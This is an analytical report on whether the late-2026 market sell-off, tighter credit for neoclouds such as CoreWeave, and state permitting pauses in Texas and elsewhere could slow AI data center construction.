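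*Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's quarterly report lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, for chips, servers, electricity and video rights, plus $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases that have not started yet. In earlier annual reports, Alphabet described its purchase commitments as mainly orders for technical infrastructure, plus the non-cancelable parts of other contracts. Once a lease is signed, the tenant usually owes the rent whether or not it fills the building. An order for chips may be easier to change, since a supplier will often accept later delivery from a customer it wants to keep.

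Alphabet has also promised to cover up to $98.5 billion of other companies' data center and power equipment costs if those companies fail to pay. These guarantees cost it little in good times, but in a slump it might have to pay for buildings that a bankrupt neocloud had rented while its own investors wanted it to save money.

Companies can most easily postpone chips they haven't ordered and sites where they haven't started building. About 60% of Alphabet's planned 2026 spending is on servers and 40% on data centers and networking, according to S&P Global (2026). Chips account for much of the spending, but companies install them near the end of a project, so a cautious company could finish a building and fill it more slowly. That would limit computing capacity sooner than canceling a building due to open in 2029.

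Companies also drop projects without spending less overall. In February 2025 analysts at the bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had canceled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts of data center capacity, and in April Microsoft confirmed that it was pausing a $1 billion project in Ohio. Its total capital spending kept rising. Canceled projects will probably make headlines this winter, but on their own they will be weak evidence of a change in total spending.

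The hyperscalers have also sold much of their future capacity. Microsoft's customers had signed contracts worth $677 billion by the end of September, 73% more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Posts 19% Revenue Growth as Azure Expands 48%* (2026). Alphabet had a backlog of $567.7 billion. A hyperscaler that stopped building might be unable to deliver what it has promised. But these contracts protect spending only as long as the customers can pay. In January, Microsoft disclosed that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its backlog, and OpenAI may want to postpone its contract if its revenue stays flat.

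### What they have said about 2027

None of the companies sounded ready to cut spending in October. *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon each signaled that they would keep investing in data centers and chips. Microsoft said its capital spending would accelerate. Alphabet had already said in July that it would spend more in 2027 than in 2026, but its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, promised details only with the fourth-quarter results, so Alphabet has not confirmed the expected $300 billion. Meta raised money to expand.

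Investors were already unhappy about heavy spending before the election. Alphabet's shares fell about 12% the day after its results, their worst day on record, even though its cloud revenue had doubled. But investors don't object to all spending. In July, Microsoft's shares rose 9% on strong cloud growth and steady capital spending, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's stock rises 9% on strong Azure revenue growth* (2026). A chief executive could conclude that spending is acceptable if revenue keeps up with it, and no hyperscaler currently thinks its revenue would grow faster with fewer chips. Subhani (2026), in *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising*, explains that hyperscalers keep spending because they regard computing capacity as the main source of competitive advantage in AI, and because supply is still short of demand.

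Since November 5, analysts' spending forecasts have changed more than the companies' plans. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) describes how, a week after the fall, analysts were trimming their estimates while the companies that rent out chips said customers were lined up for years. None of the five hyperscalers appears to have announced a spending cut by early December, but Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta don't normally report again until late January or early February, so they have had no routine occasion to announce one.

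CFi.CN's *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (2026) reports a larger revision on December 7, when Bloomberg Intelligence, a research group, lowered its forecast for neoclouds' capital spending from 2027 to 2030 by about 40%. It lowered its forecasts for Microsoft by 11% and for Amazon by 2%. The larger cut for neoclouds than for hyperscalers is what one would expect from Baker, Stein and Wurgler's results, although the analysts also blamed permits and construction delays. It is odd that Microsoft's forecast was cut more than Amazon's, because only Microsoft has positive free cash flow.

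Applied to this year's plans, those two cuts would remove about $23 billion, or 6%, from a combined $390 billion. Ma projects that the five hyperscalers' spending will rise by about a quarter in 2027, to $1 trillion, and then stay at that level each year through 2030. Cuts of this size would therefore slow the growth in 2027 without reversing it. Apollo's chief economist also thinks the growth in hyperscalers' AI spending may have peaked, according to CFi.CN's *AI资本支出预期大幅下调 新云股集体承压* (2026). Spending can keep rising after its growth peaks, and growth was likely to slow after a year in which Alphabet roughly doubled its spending.

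### What spending did after earlier shocks

Before this sell-off, AI shares had fallen sharply three times since the start of 2025, and spending rose after each fall. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a strong model that it said had been cheap to train, and investors worried that AI would need fewer chips. In April 2025 Trump's tariffs caused the whole market to fall. In July 2026 investors doubted that profits would keep up with capital spending, a concern similar to the current one.

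| Shock | Fall in shares | Spending afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom crash, 2000–2002 | Nasdaq Composite down 78% in 31 months | US telecom companies cut capital spending by roughly half by 2003 |
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Nvidia down 17% in a day | Alphabet planned $75 billion for 2025, up from about $53 billion in 2024 |
| Tariffs, April 2025 | Composite down 11% in two days | Alphabet raised its plan to $85 billion in July, then $91–93 billion in October |
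| AI sell-off, July 2026 | Composite down 10% from its June peak | Alphabet kept its new plan of up to $205 billion and spent a record amount in the third quarter |

Alphabet's quarterly capital spending roughly tripled between early 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, rising every quarter. The October 2025 figure comes from a summary of Alphabet's earnings call by moomoo, a brokerage platform. *Tech stock sell-off tests AI hype* (Subhani, 2026) reports the July 2026 Nasdaq figures and a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that spending by nine large American and Chinese cloud companies will rise from $887 billion in 2026 to about $1.3 trillion in 2027.

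This is fairly strong evidence that hyperscalers don't cut spending because of a few weeks of falling share prices. It is weaker evidence about a long decline, because prices recovered within weeks or months each time, so the executives never had to decide whether to keep building with their shares down for a year. On December 4, the Composite had been below its record for about two months, already longer than some of those scares lasted.

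The telecom crash went on for years. In the late 1990s, companies such as Global Crossing and WorldCom raced to lay fiber-optic cable for the internet. Many of these companies were new, made little profit and depended on borrowing and selling new shares. They built far more than anyone needed at the time, and most of the fiber carried no traffic. When investors stopped funding them, they could not continue building, and because they had few customers, nobody had much reason to rescue them. Global Crossing and WorldCom both went bankrupt in 2002.

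The three recent shocks are likely to be a better guide than the telecom crash, mainly because today's hyperscalers earn large profits from other businesses and have customers waiting for their computing capacity. But hyperscalers differ less from the telecom builders than they did in 2025, because most of them now spend more than they take in and some of their largest customers are AI developers that depend on investors' money. The neoclouds resemble the telecom builders much more closely than the hyperscalers do.

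Telecom companies kept increasing their spending through 2000, although the Nasdaq had peaked that March, because they were finishing projects they had already started. If the hyperscalers report record spending for the last quarter of 2026, it will mostly reflect orders placed before November. Their budgets for the second half of 2027 will be a better indication of whether the sell-off has made them spend less.

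### Whether a correction could prolong the boom

Some people in finance think lower share prices are good for the AI industry. Ed Yardeni, a veteran market analyst whom Ma cites, argues that when money is scarcer, companies choose projects more carefully and are less likely to overbuild. In Croucher (2026), *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, Richard Saperstein of the investment firm Treasury Partners says slower spending would stretch the cycle over more years and could leave the hyperscalers with more cash. The consultancy Oxford Economics adds that weaker demand for chips would lower inflation and long-term interest rates, making later construction cheaper to finance.

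Suppose the industry would otherwise spend $800 billion, $1.1 trillion and $1.4 trillion in three successive years, then crash to $700 billion in the fourth and $500 billion in the fifth. With an early correction, it might instead spend $800 billion, $950 billion, $1 trillion, $1.05 trillion and $1.1 trillion. That is $400 billion more over the five years, but $550 billion less over the first three. An investor could fairly call this a longer boom. For Amodei, who wants extra time in the next year or two, it would also be a slowdown, though companies would build faster in the fourth and fifth years than they otherwise would have.

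The argument holds only if a small correction prevents a large one, and there is little evidence that it does. Yardeni made his case in late October, before the worst of the falls, and suggested that more nervousness could be a chance to buy. He may well be right, but the July sell-off was also supposed to make investors more selective, and it did not prevent November's.

Croucher argues more broadly that "what is bad for AI's investors is not necessarily bad for AI." He points out that demand eventually caught up with the telecom networks, even though many of their builders had failed. Those who bought the networks cheaply could offer cheap internet services, so investors' losses helped pay for the next stage of the internet.

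AI data centers would hold their value less well than optical fiber. James Ooi of the brokerage Tiger Brokers tells Subhani that fiber lasts for decades, while AI chips may be obsolete within a few years. He expects the land, buildings, power and cooling to serve several generations of chips. If construction stopped for three years, a buyer could still get a good building and power connection, but would probably have to spend heavily on new chips before it could train a frontier model. An AI bust would therefore probably leave behind less of use per dollar than the telecom bust did.

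The opposing view is that spending depends on confidence, which can keep falling once it starts to fall. Hyperscalers are building for demand that they expect in two or three years, and some of their customers will pay with money from investors who share that expectation. If one large company cut its budget because it had lost faith in that demand, its suppliers would lose sales and its rivals' shareholders would ask why those companies were still building. Because competition keeps these companies spending now, a cut by one could make it easier for the others to stop.

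Alphabet's accounts suggest that this process has a limit for the hyperscalers. Lost confidence could remove most of the spending growth planned for 2027, but cash from search, advertising and cloud services would still pay for a great deal of construction. Spending would fall well below the 2026 level only if that income fell or executives decided that AI was not worth the money. Companies without such income lack this protection. Croucher himself warns that the correction would do much more damage if the problem spread from share prices to credit.

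## How dearer borrowing could stop data centers

Neoclouds borrow most of the money for their data centers, usually one project at a time, so lenders can stop a project even if its customer still wants it. If lenders refuse, the neocloud has to sell shares, persuade customers to pay in advance or leave the site empty, because it has no large profits from other businesses to spend instead.

### How one data center gets its money

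The neocloud needs a customer before it can borrow. A hyperscaler or an AI developer promises to rent computing capacity for several years, often before the building exists, and the neocloud takes that promise to lenders. The lenders look closely at who the customer is, because they expect the customer's payments to repay the loan.

The neocloud then creates a separate company, known as a special-purpose vehicle, which takes out the loan and holds the chips, the customer's contract and the right to use the site. If the neocloud goes bankrupt, its other creditors can't easily claim the chips, and the project's lenders can keep collecting the customer's payments. CoreWeave is arranging such a loan for a site in Dalton, Georgia. *CoreWeave, Who Borrowed, and Who Pays* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that a subsidiary will borrow up to $4.35 billion and repay it from a contract with Meta,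 and that CoreWeave will not guarantee the debt.

A data center's building often belongs to a company that rents it out. That company borrows from banks to construct the building and may pay interest for a year or more before it collects any rent. Once the building is ready, the owner repays the banks with a longer and usually cheaper loan or bond, and the rent covers the interest. Lenders' terms for these owners can change quickly. In June, Applied Digital sold $1.59 billion of bonds at 7% for a CoreWeave data center, down from 10% the previous November, according to *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026).

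The chips are installed last and usually cost more than the building. Lenders commit a maximum sum and pay it out as the neocloud buys and installs the equipment. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals*, reviewed seven of CoreWeave's loan agreements and found that lenders cover between 60% and 90% of the equipment's cost, and CoreWeave has to fund the rest. Customers pay into an account that belongs to the project, and the lenders take what they are owed before CoreWeave gets anything.

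Suppose the chips for one site cost $3 billion. Lenders put up $2.1 billion for five years at 7%, and the neocloud puts up the other $900 million. The customer's payments leave $720 million a year after electricity, rent and staff. Equal installments on the loan come to $512 million a year, so the project earns 1.4 times what it owes each year. Repayments on two of CoreWeave's older loans are based on the same ratio.

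### How the plan can fail

If lenders want 10% interest instead of 7%, and still want the project to earn 1.4 times its loan installments, they will lend only $1.95 billion, and the neocloud's own share of the cost will rise from $900 million to $1.05 billion. At 16%, they will lend $1.68 billion, and the neocloud's share will be $1.32 billion. It has to raise the extra money by selling shares or borrowing in its own name, probably at a time when investors like neither its shares nor its bonds. It can't easily charge the customer more, because they agreed on a price at the start.

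Higher rates can also hurt projects that already have their loans. CoreWeave's project loans carry interest rates between 2.25 and 13 percentage points above SOFR, a short-term rate that moves with the Federal Reserve's. A borrower that hasn't hedged therefore pays more when the Fed raises rates. The owner of a new building also faces higher payments if rates have risen by the time the construction loan must be refinanced. Refinancing $1.59 billion at 10% instead of 7% adds about $48 million a year in interest, while the rent stays the same. If nobody will refinance the loan, the banks must extend it or take the building.

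Delays are expensive even if interest rates don't rise. In the example, opening six months late costs the project $360 million of income. CoreWeave's four newest loans have monthly repayment schedules fixed at signing. If the project's repayments had already begun, it would owe $256 million over those six months while earning nothing. Its chips would also be six months closer to obsolescence, and many contracts let the customer cancel if the site opens too late.

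Losing a customer does the most damage, because the lenders relied on that customer when they made the loan. Under one CoreWeave loan, repayments stay the same when a customer's contract shrinks, unless the lenders agree to reduce them. Some loans also last longer than the contracts behind them. *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) describes a $2.6 billion loan from August that runs for about five years, while the customer contracts average about three. In the example, the neocloud would still owe $926 million after three years. To keep up its payments, it would have to earn at least 71% of its original income after costs by renting out three-year-old chips. That may be easy while computing capacity is scarce, but it could be impossible in a glut.

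### The state of credit

Borrowing was already expensive when the votes came in. The US government was paying nearly 5% on ten-year bonds in late November, and the Fed was still raising rates, according to Croucher. Companies pay the government's rate plus a premium because they are more likely to default. When inflation worries push up government bond yields, an AI company therefore pays more to borrow, even if its own prospects have not changed.

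The extra charge for risk had also risen before the election. By October 15, insuring CoreWeave's debt for five years cost more than 1,000 basis points a year, or over $10 for every $100 of debt. Reuters' *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* (2026) reports that CoreWeave then owed nearly $50 billion and that some of its bonds due in 2032 were selling for 77 cents on the dollar. By November 5, the insurance cost had risen by less than another 270 basis points, so most of the stress was there before the election results were known.

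*What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (Owen, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's 2032 bond yielded more than 16% on November 6. CoreWeave still pays the 9.625% interest it promised when it issued the bond. The 16% is the annual return for someone who buys the bond cheaply now and receives all the promised payments. It is also roughly the rate CoreWeave would have to offer on a new bond not backed by chips or contracts.

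The hyperscalers are borrowing more than ever. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds this year. That equals more than a third of the five hyperscalers' planned capital spending, although some of the money may replace older debt. Investors are still lending to these companies, but they have so many new bonds to choose from that they may demand higher interest from all borrowers.

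Some AI debt does not appear on the hyperscalers' balance sheets. In October 2025, Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl set up a company to build Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana for about $27 billion. Blue Owl's funds own 80% of the company, which owes the construction debt. Meta can leave the lease after four years, but doing so would be expensive because it has promised to cover part of any loss in the site's value. The European Central Bank counts more than $4 trillion of AI commitments outside the big technology companies' accounts, according to *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Not all of that is debt, but much of it would have to be paid if demand for AI fell short.

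In a warning Reuters reported in late November, the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. The ECB notes in the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that circular financing, in which suppliers fund their own customers, makes it hard to tell how much real demand there is. According to Croucher, the ECB also warned that a debt-funded boom could end in overbuilding and losses for lenders even if AI transforms the economy. But it concedes that hyperscalers' earnings have so far broadly kept up with expectations.

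These warnings are better evidence about how a credit problem would spread than about whether one will stop construction. Central banks worry about banks, insurers and pension funds, and they would publish much the same warning even if they thought the chance of a bad outcome was one in ten. The comparison with subprime mortgages, which set off the 2008 financial crisis, is apt in that it may be hard to find out who would bear the losses. It is weaker in that some data center borrowers, unlike subprime borrowers, have a contract with Meta.

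### What CoreWeave's insurance price implies

Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026) reports that five-year credit default swaps on CoreWeave were priced at a record 1,267.9 basis points on November 5. At that price, insuring $100 of CoreWeave's debt would cost about $12.68 a year. If CoreWeave defaults, the seller of the insurance covers the loss on the debt, which traders often assume is 60%, or $60 in this case.

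The seller breaks even when the yearly premium equals the expected yearly payout. Dividing $12.68 by $60 gives an implied default rate of about 21% a year. Because that rate applies continuously to the companies that haven't yet defaulted, about 19 of 100 identical companies would fail in the first year, about 19% of the remaining 81 in the second, and so on. About 35 would be left after five years, so the implied chance of default within five years is about 65%.

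| Company | Date | Cost of insurance (basis points a year) | Implied default rate per year | Implied chance of default in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | November 5 | 1,267.9 | 21% | 65% |
| SoftBank | October 15 | 424 | 7% | 30% |
| Oracle | November 24 | 356 | 6% | 26% |
| Intel | November 5 | 149.7 | 2.5% | 12% |
| Nvidia | November 24 | 142.7 | 2.4% | 11% |

The Oracle and Nvidia prices come from 财联社's *AI债务风险骤升* (2026), which also reports that CoreWeave's price reached 1,534 basis points on November 25. At that price, the same calculation gives 72%.

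Nvidia's figure shows these are poor estimates of the real risk. The company is extremely profitable and had an AA credit rating at the time, though the rating agency S&P put it under review for a possible downgrade the next day. Historically, fewer than one in a hundred companies with that rating have defaulted within five years. Sellers of insurance charge more than the expected payout because they want to be compensated for the chance of a large loss, especially one that would come when their other investments were also doing badly, as it would in an AI bust.

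The price of insurance can also rise because more people want it. In *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes*, DiMauro (2026) reported in October that investors were buying up swaps on indebted AI companies. A bank that has lent to several data centers might buy insurance on CoreWeave because it can't get any on the smaller borrowers. That raises the price even if nothing has changed at CoreWeave.

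The implied chance of default also depends on the assumed loss. CoreWeave's project lenders have first claim on most of its customers' payments, so holders of its ordinary bonds might lose more than 60% in a default. If they lost 80%, the same price would imply a 55% chance of default over five years.

Implied default rates overstate the risk by a much larger factor for strong companies than for weak ones. *Bond Prices, Default Probabilities and Risk Premiums* (John Hull, Mirela Predescu and Alan White, 2005) compared the default rates implied by bond prices with actual default rates. For A-rated companies, the implied rate was about ten times the actual one. For B-rated companies, which are well into junk territory, it was only slightly higher. So Intel's 12% may be nearly all compensation for bearing risk, but a good part of CoreWeave's 65% probably reflects a real chance of default.

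### What lenders and customers have done since November 5

CoreWeave responded to its high borrowing costs by saying on November 10 that it did not intend to issue more unsecured debt at current yields through 2027. Unsecured senior and convertible notes accounted for $14.5 billion of the $25.9 billion increase in its debt in the first nine months of the year, according to Cape Fear Advisors. CoreWeave also has to repay about $11 billion of principal in 2027. Its quarterly revenue rose 168% to $3.66 billion (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*), but it plans to spend about three times its annual revenue on equipment and buildings this year.

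Lenders were still willing to finance a CoreWeave project with a strong customer. In late November, CoreWeave's own bondholders were demanding more than twice the 7% rate on the planned Dalton loan, which Ehsan (2026) described in *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan*. Investors placed over $10 billion of orders for the $4.35 billion loan, and the final margin was 25 basis points lower than first discussed, according to 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款* (2026).

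CoreWeave agreed to pay 3 percentage points over SOFR on the loan, compared with 2.25 on a March loan that also relied on Meta. The difference comes to about $33 million a year on the full amount, which would not stop a multibillion-dollar project. Some of the increase probably dates from before the election.

New shares were more expensive for CoreWeave's owners. On December 7 the trading firm Jane Street agreed to pay $3 billion for CoreWeave stock and warrants at $60 a share, down from the $109 it had paid in April, according to *CoreWeave says it has funded its AI cloud contracts through 2027* (Stanciuc, 2026). Each share comes with the right to buy another at $95 until 2031. Cape Fear Advisors values that right at $18 to $32, so Jane Street in effect paid between $28 and $42 for the share itself, less than the market price of about $48.

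CoreWeave says it can now fund its existing contracts through 2027 with the loan, other share sales and a large customer's prepayment. This greatly reduces the danger of its running out of money next year, but any new contracts will need new money. Management has argued that the company's backlog, which was $132.5 billion in November, covers its debts. However, the backlog turns into revenue only as sites open, and EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Fall 25% While Credit Swaps Top 1,000 Basis Points* (2026) points out that part of it depends on delivering the service.

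Chipmakers may offer their customers less financial support. Nvidia has invested in its customers and backed some of their data center loans, but now says it will be "disciplined and selective" about such support, according to Croucher. Losing it could seriously hurt a neocloud that has no customer like Meta.

Microsoft has also become choosier, and its decisions may matter more to smaller neoclouds than a rise of one or two percentage points in interest rates. Reuters reported on November 5 that Microsoft was tightening oversight of some projects from Nebius, IREN and Nscale, a British neocloud. EconoTimes' *IREN and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule; Delays Possible* (2026) adds that Microsoft was dropping some developments it considered risky and deciding whether to sign new agreements. IREN's Texas site may open weeks or months late, and its unfinished wiring has caused concern.

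Nscale has lost the most so far. Microsoft canceled a British project in October, which put Nscale's plans to list its shares at risk, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*. By November 5, Microsoft had left three Nscale projects, according to 格隆汇 (2026) in *微软已退出三个Nscale项目*, which blames delays and rising costs for Microsoft's cooler attitude to neoclouds. Microsoft also turned down an option to more than double its deal with Nscale in Texas, which could have brought Nscale tens of billions of dollars, according to ServerNews (2026) in *Microsoft не воспользовалась опционом на расширение многомиллиардного договора аренды ИИ ЦОД Nscale*. The existing agreement continues.

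ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026) reports that Microsoft lowered its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion, and that its finance chief, Amy Hood, said neoclouds' delays had held spending below expectations. Microsoft made the cut before the sell-off, so the sell-off can't have caused it. A better explanation is that Microsoft wanted to spend the money but couldn't because its suppliers had fallen behind.

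But the sell-off makes these delays harder to survive. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) reports that IREN earned $200 million from its AI cloud business in the latest quarter, an annual rate of $800 million, and pushed its target of more than $4 billion a year back into 2027. Such a company can wait out a delay if its lenders are patient, but if they are nervous, it can lose the customer over a late site and then lose the loan.

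### What happens to the chips if a neocloud fails

A bankrupt neocloud would probably keep most of its working data centers running. American companies that can't pay their debts often continue to operate under court protection while they negotiate with creditors. Core Scientific, which ran data centers for mining bitcoin, filed for bankruptcy in December 2022, kept mining, and left court protection in January 2024. In June 2024 it agreed to host CoreWeave's AI chips.

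The separate project companies should make this easier. If CoreWeave failed, Meta would still want the capacity at Dalton. To keep receiving Meta's payments, the lenders could hire another operator or sell the whole project. CoreWeave's shareholders and ordinary bondholders would take heavy losses, but those losses would not shut down the chips.

The change of owner might not go smoothly. Engineers could leave, and moving chips to another building takes time and requires a site with enough power. A bankruptcy court can also let a company drop contracts that lose money, so customers with cheap deals might have to pay more. A large sale of used chips could lower rental prices, which would help developers but make lenders more cautious about the next neocloud, whose loans would be secured by similar chips.

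Projects under construction are much more exposed.

| Stage when the neocloud fails | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Chips running for a customer | They keep running, perhaps under a new owner |
| Building ready, chips on order | The supplier sells the chips elsewhere, and the building waits for a tenant |
| Building half finished | Work stops until the lenders find a buyer or more money |
| Land and plans only | The project probably dies, unless its power connection attracts a buyer |

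Even then, the world may lose less compute than the canceled projects would have provided. While chips are scarce, a supplier can sell a failed neocloud's order to a hyperscaler. The loss is larger if other companies have no powered buildings ready for the chips, or if so many buyers cut their orders that chipmakers reduce production, which could happen if several neoclouds failed during a general loss of confidence.

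### How much capacity depends on weak borrowers

There is no reliable public count of planned capacity by borrowers' financial strength, but spending gives a rough idea. CoreWeave expects capital spending of $37–39 billion in 2026. If all other neoclouds together spend one to two times as much, the group's total would be about $76–114 billion. The five hyperscalers plan to spend nearly $800 billion, so neoclouds would account for roughly 9–12% of the combined spending.

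Oracle is a hyperscaler, but the insurance market treats it as a much riskier borrower than Microsoft or Alphabet. Adding its spending of somewhat under $60 billion brings the share that depends on weaker borrowers to about 15–19%. Counting Oracle as a weaker borrower is probably too pessimistic, because it has a large and profitable software business.

Both ranges could be far off. Hyperscalers' budgets include non-AI spending, such as Amazon's warehouses, so neoclouds' share of AI computing capacity may be higher than their share of spending. The totals also leave out companies like Applied Digital that borrow to construct buildings for others, and they exclude SpaceX because its spending includes rockets. But they count some money twice, because a hyperscaler may count a long lease on a neocloud's site as its own capital spending.

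Between a tenth and a fifth of planned capacity therefore seems to depend on companies that could have serious trouble borrowing, but much less than that is likely to be lost. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud in this estimate, says it has the money for its signed contracts through 2027, and lenders are still competing to finance projects for customers like Meta. If neoclouds cut their spending by 40%, as Bloomberg Intelligence's new forecast for the rest of the decade implies, the combined total would fall by 3.5–5%, or by less if stronger companies bought some of the chips instead. The projects most at risk don't yet have a customer, a loan or a building, and few would have added computing capacity before 2028.

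## Whether states and Congress could hold up construction

A developer that has a customer, a loan and a supply of chips still needs permission to build and a connection to the grid. US states control most of these approvals, and in November voters in several states elected governors who had promised to withhold them, at least temporarily.

### Who can refuse what

A large data center needs properly zoned land, pollution permits, a grid connection and a price for its electricity. It doesn't need a tax break, but tax breaks influence where developers build.

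| What the developer wants | Who usually decides |
|---|---|
| Land use | City or county, through zoning |
| Air permit for backup generators and gas turbines | State environmental agency, under the federal Clean Air Act |
| Permits for construction runoff and wastewater | State environmental agency, under the federal Clean Water Act |
| Grid connection | Utility or grid operator, mostly under state rules |
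| Electricity rates | State utility commission |
| Exemption from sales tax | State legislature and governor |
| Property tax breaks | City, county or school district |

Congress wrote the main pollution laws, but state agencies issue nearly all the permits. Federal agencies decide only in special cases, such as when a site is on federal land or construction would fill in wetlands. A state agency can stop a data center by not acting on its application, but Congress would have to pass a law to do so.

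A developer blocked by one town can try the next county, but a statewide freeze is much harder to avoid. Utility commissions can also reduce the number of proposed projects without banning any. In July 2025 Ohio's commission made large new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. The utility's pending requests then fell from about 30 gigawatts (GW) to 13 GW. Developers often ask several utilities for power for a single data center, so many of the dropped requests were probably speculative, and Ohio lost much less real construction than those figures suggest.

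### Abbott's pause in Texas

Texas has more data centers than any state except Virginia, and about a quarter of the American AI build-out is planned there, according to Bickerton (2026), in *Texas hits brakes on data centers*. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, spent years attracting data centers. In 2015 he signed a law that exempts large ones from sales tax for 20 years. Then rural communities began to object to the data centers' demands on their water and power, and by June 2026 Abbott wanted to end the tax break.

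In August Texas Governor Greg Abbott asked the state's grid operator, ERCOT, and its electricity regulators to audit every data center seeking a connection, and he paused approvals to power up large new ones. About 300 projects faced possible delays, but the directive did not cover many others, according to KUT's *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). A developer could also avoid waiting for the grid by planning its own gas plant.

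Abbott closed off that option on September 21, when he told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) to stop issuing permits to data centers until ERCOT completed its audit (Lopez, 2026, *Abbott directs TCEQ to pause data center permits*). TCEQ issues the air permits that gas turbines need and the stormwater permits that builders need before they clear a site.

Texas kept permitting data centers after Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause. Two advocacy groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker, identified 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order (Baddour 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). Some construction permits had gone through an automated filing system that was still running. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) then suspended 17 approvals and made developers apply on paper (Mesa 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts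 Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*).

Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the pause a scam and predicted that he would lift it the day after the election. Abbott lost to her, and on November 13, nine days later than she had predicted, his office told TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering information. By November 16 the agency was issuing permits again. The Gilmer Mirror carried the Texas Tribune's report of the change, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). ERCOT had heard from 433 of the 465 large users it had questioned, but permitting resumed before the public could see its findings, which it did not plan to publish until December 10.

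One of the first approvals was for a gas plant for SpaceX's proposed $24 billion data center at Starbase, in the south of the state. Mesa reports that the plant's 35 turbines would produce about 750 megawatts.

The permit freeze lasted eight weeks. By itself it probably delayed few openings, because large projects often wait longer than that for transformers or turbines. Hinojosa has promised a longer freeze.

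### What Hinojosa can do, and when

Hinojosa takes office on January 19, 2027. She wants a moratorium on new permits until the legislature passes protections for Texans, though projects already under construction would reportedly be exempt (EconoTimes, *Nomura Sees Greater Permitting Risk for Data Center Projects Planned for 2028*, 2026). Developers therefore have about nine weeks between Abbott's restart and her inauguration to get permits. A state agency can't process every application in that time, but the best-prepared developers should get theirs approved.

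On her first day she can replace Abbott's directives with her own and choose who chairs TCEQ and the utility commission. She cannot dismiss the other commissioners, whom Abbott appointed to staggered six-year terms, and she can nominate replacements only as seats open, subject to state senate approval. Abbott's freeze worked, more or less, because the agency went along with it. If the commissioners refuse to follow hers, she has no quick way to force them. Developers could also sue, since Texas law requires TCEQ to grant an air permit within a reasonable time to an applicant who meets the standards.

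A law would be much harder to resist. The legislature meets from January 12 to May 31, and bills that pass in the spring generally take effect on September 1. A moratorium that began on inauguration day would last a little over four months if it ended with the session, or more than seven if it continued until the new laws took effect. In *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis just before the election, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) considered a continuous freeze from September lasting eight months to nearly a year, which Abbott's restart has made impossible.

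Texas can also legislate faster than usual. The governor can declare a subject an emergency, which lets lawmakers vote on it in the first 60 days of the session. A bill that wins two thirds of each chamber can take effect immediately. According to Mesa, 23 senators already back a bill to repeal the sales tax exemption, including the Republican who chairs the finance committee. That is more than two thirds of the 31-member senate, but the bill would also need two thirds of the house to take effect immediately.

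Repealing the sales tax exemption would make building in Texas more expensive but would not stop anyone from building. The state's sales tax is 6.25%, so a developer that buys $10 billion of servers would pay about $625 million more. That could push some projects to states with better terms. Paying the tax is probably cheaper than moving for a developer that is short of computing capacity and already has power in Texas.

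The laws Hinojosa wants would mostly set conditions for building. Developers would have to hire licensed union labor, show that households won't pay more for power or water, give communities a say over locations and stop using nondisclosure agreements. Unions gain nothing from the labor requirement if nobody builds, so some of her supporters have a reason to want the moratorium to end. Since winning, she has told CNN, "It is not that I hate data centers," and said she looks forward to working with Elon Musk if it benefits Texans.

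This makes a deal likely at some point, but Abbott's late burst of permits may have delayed it. Analysts at TD Cowen expect the permits to make Democrats push harder for Hinojosa to take a firm stand, which lowers the chance of an early agreement with developers. She also spent months accusing Abbott of a fake moratorium, so she can't easily begin with a weak one. The most likely result seems to be a real pause of several months, followed by a law with expensive but achievable conditions.

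### Georgia, New York, Oregon and Ohio

According to Mesa, Georgia's next governor will be Keisha Lance Bottoms, a Democrat who promised voters a statewide pause. She will have less control over electricity than Hinojosa, because Georgians elect their utility commissioners. In December 2025 the commission approved nearly 10 GW of new power supply, mainly to serve data centers. To impose the pause, Bottoms would have to work through the environmental agency or persuade the legislature.

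In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, issued the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers. New York has far less planned capacity than Texas, so the moratorium matters mostly as an example to other states, and lawmakers in more than a dozen of them considered similar limits this year.

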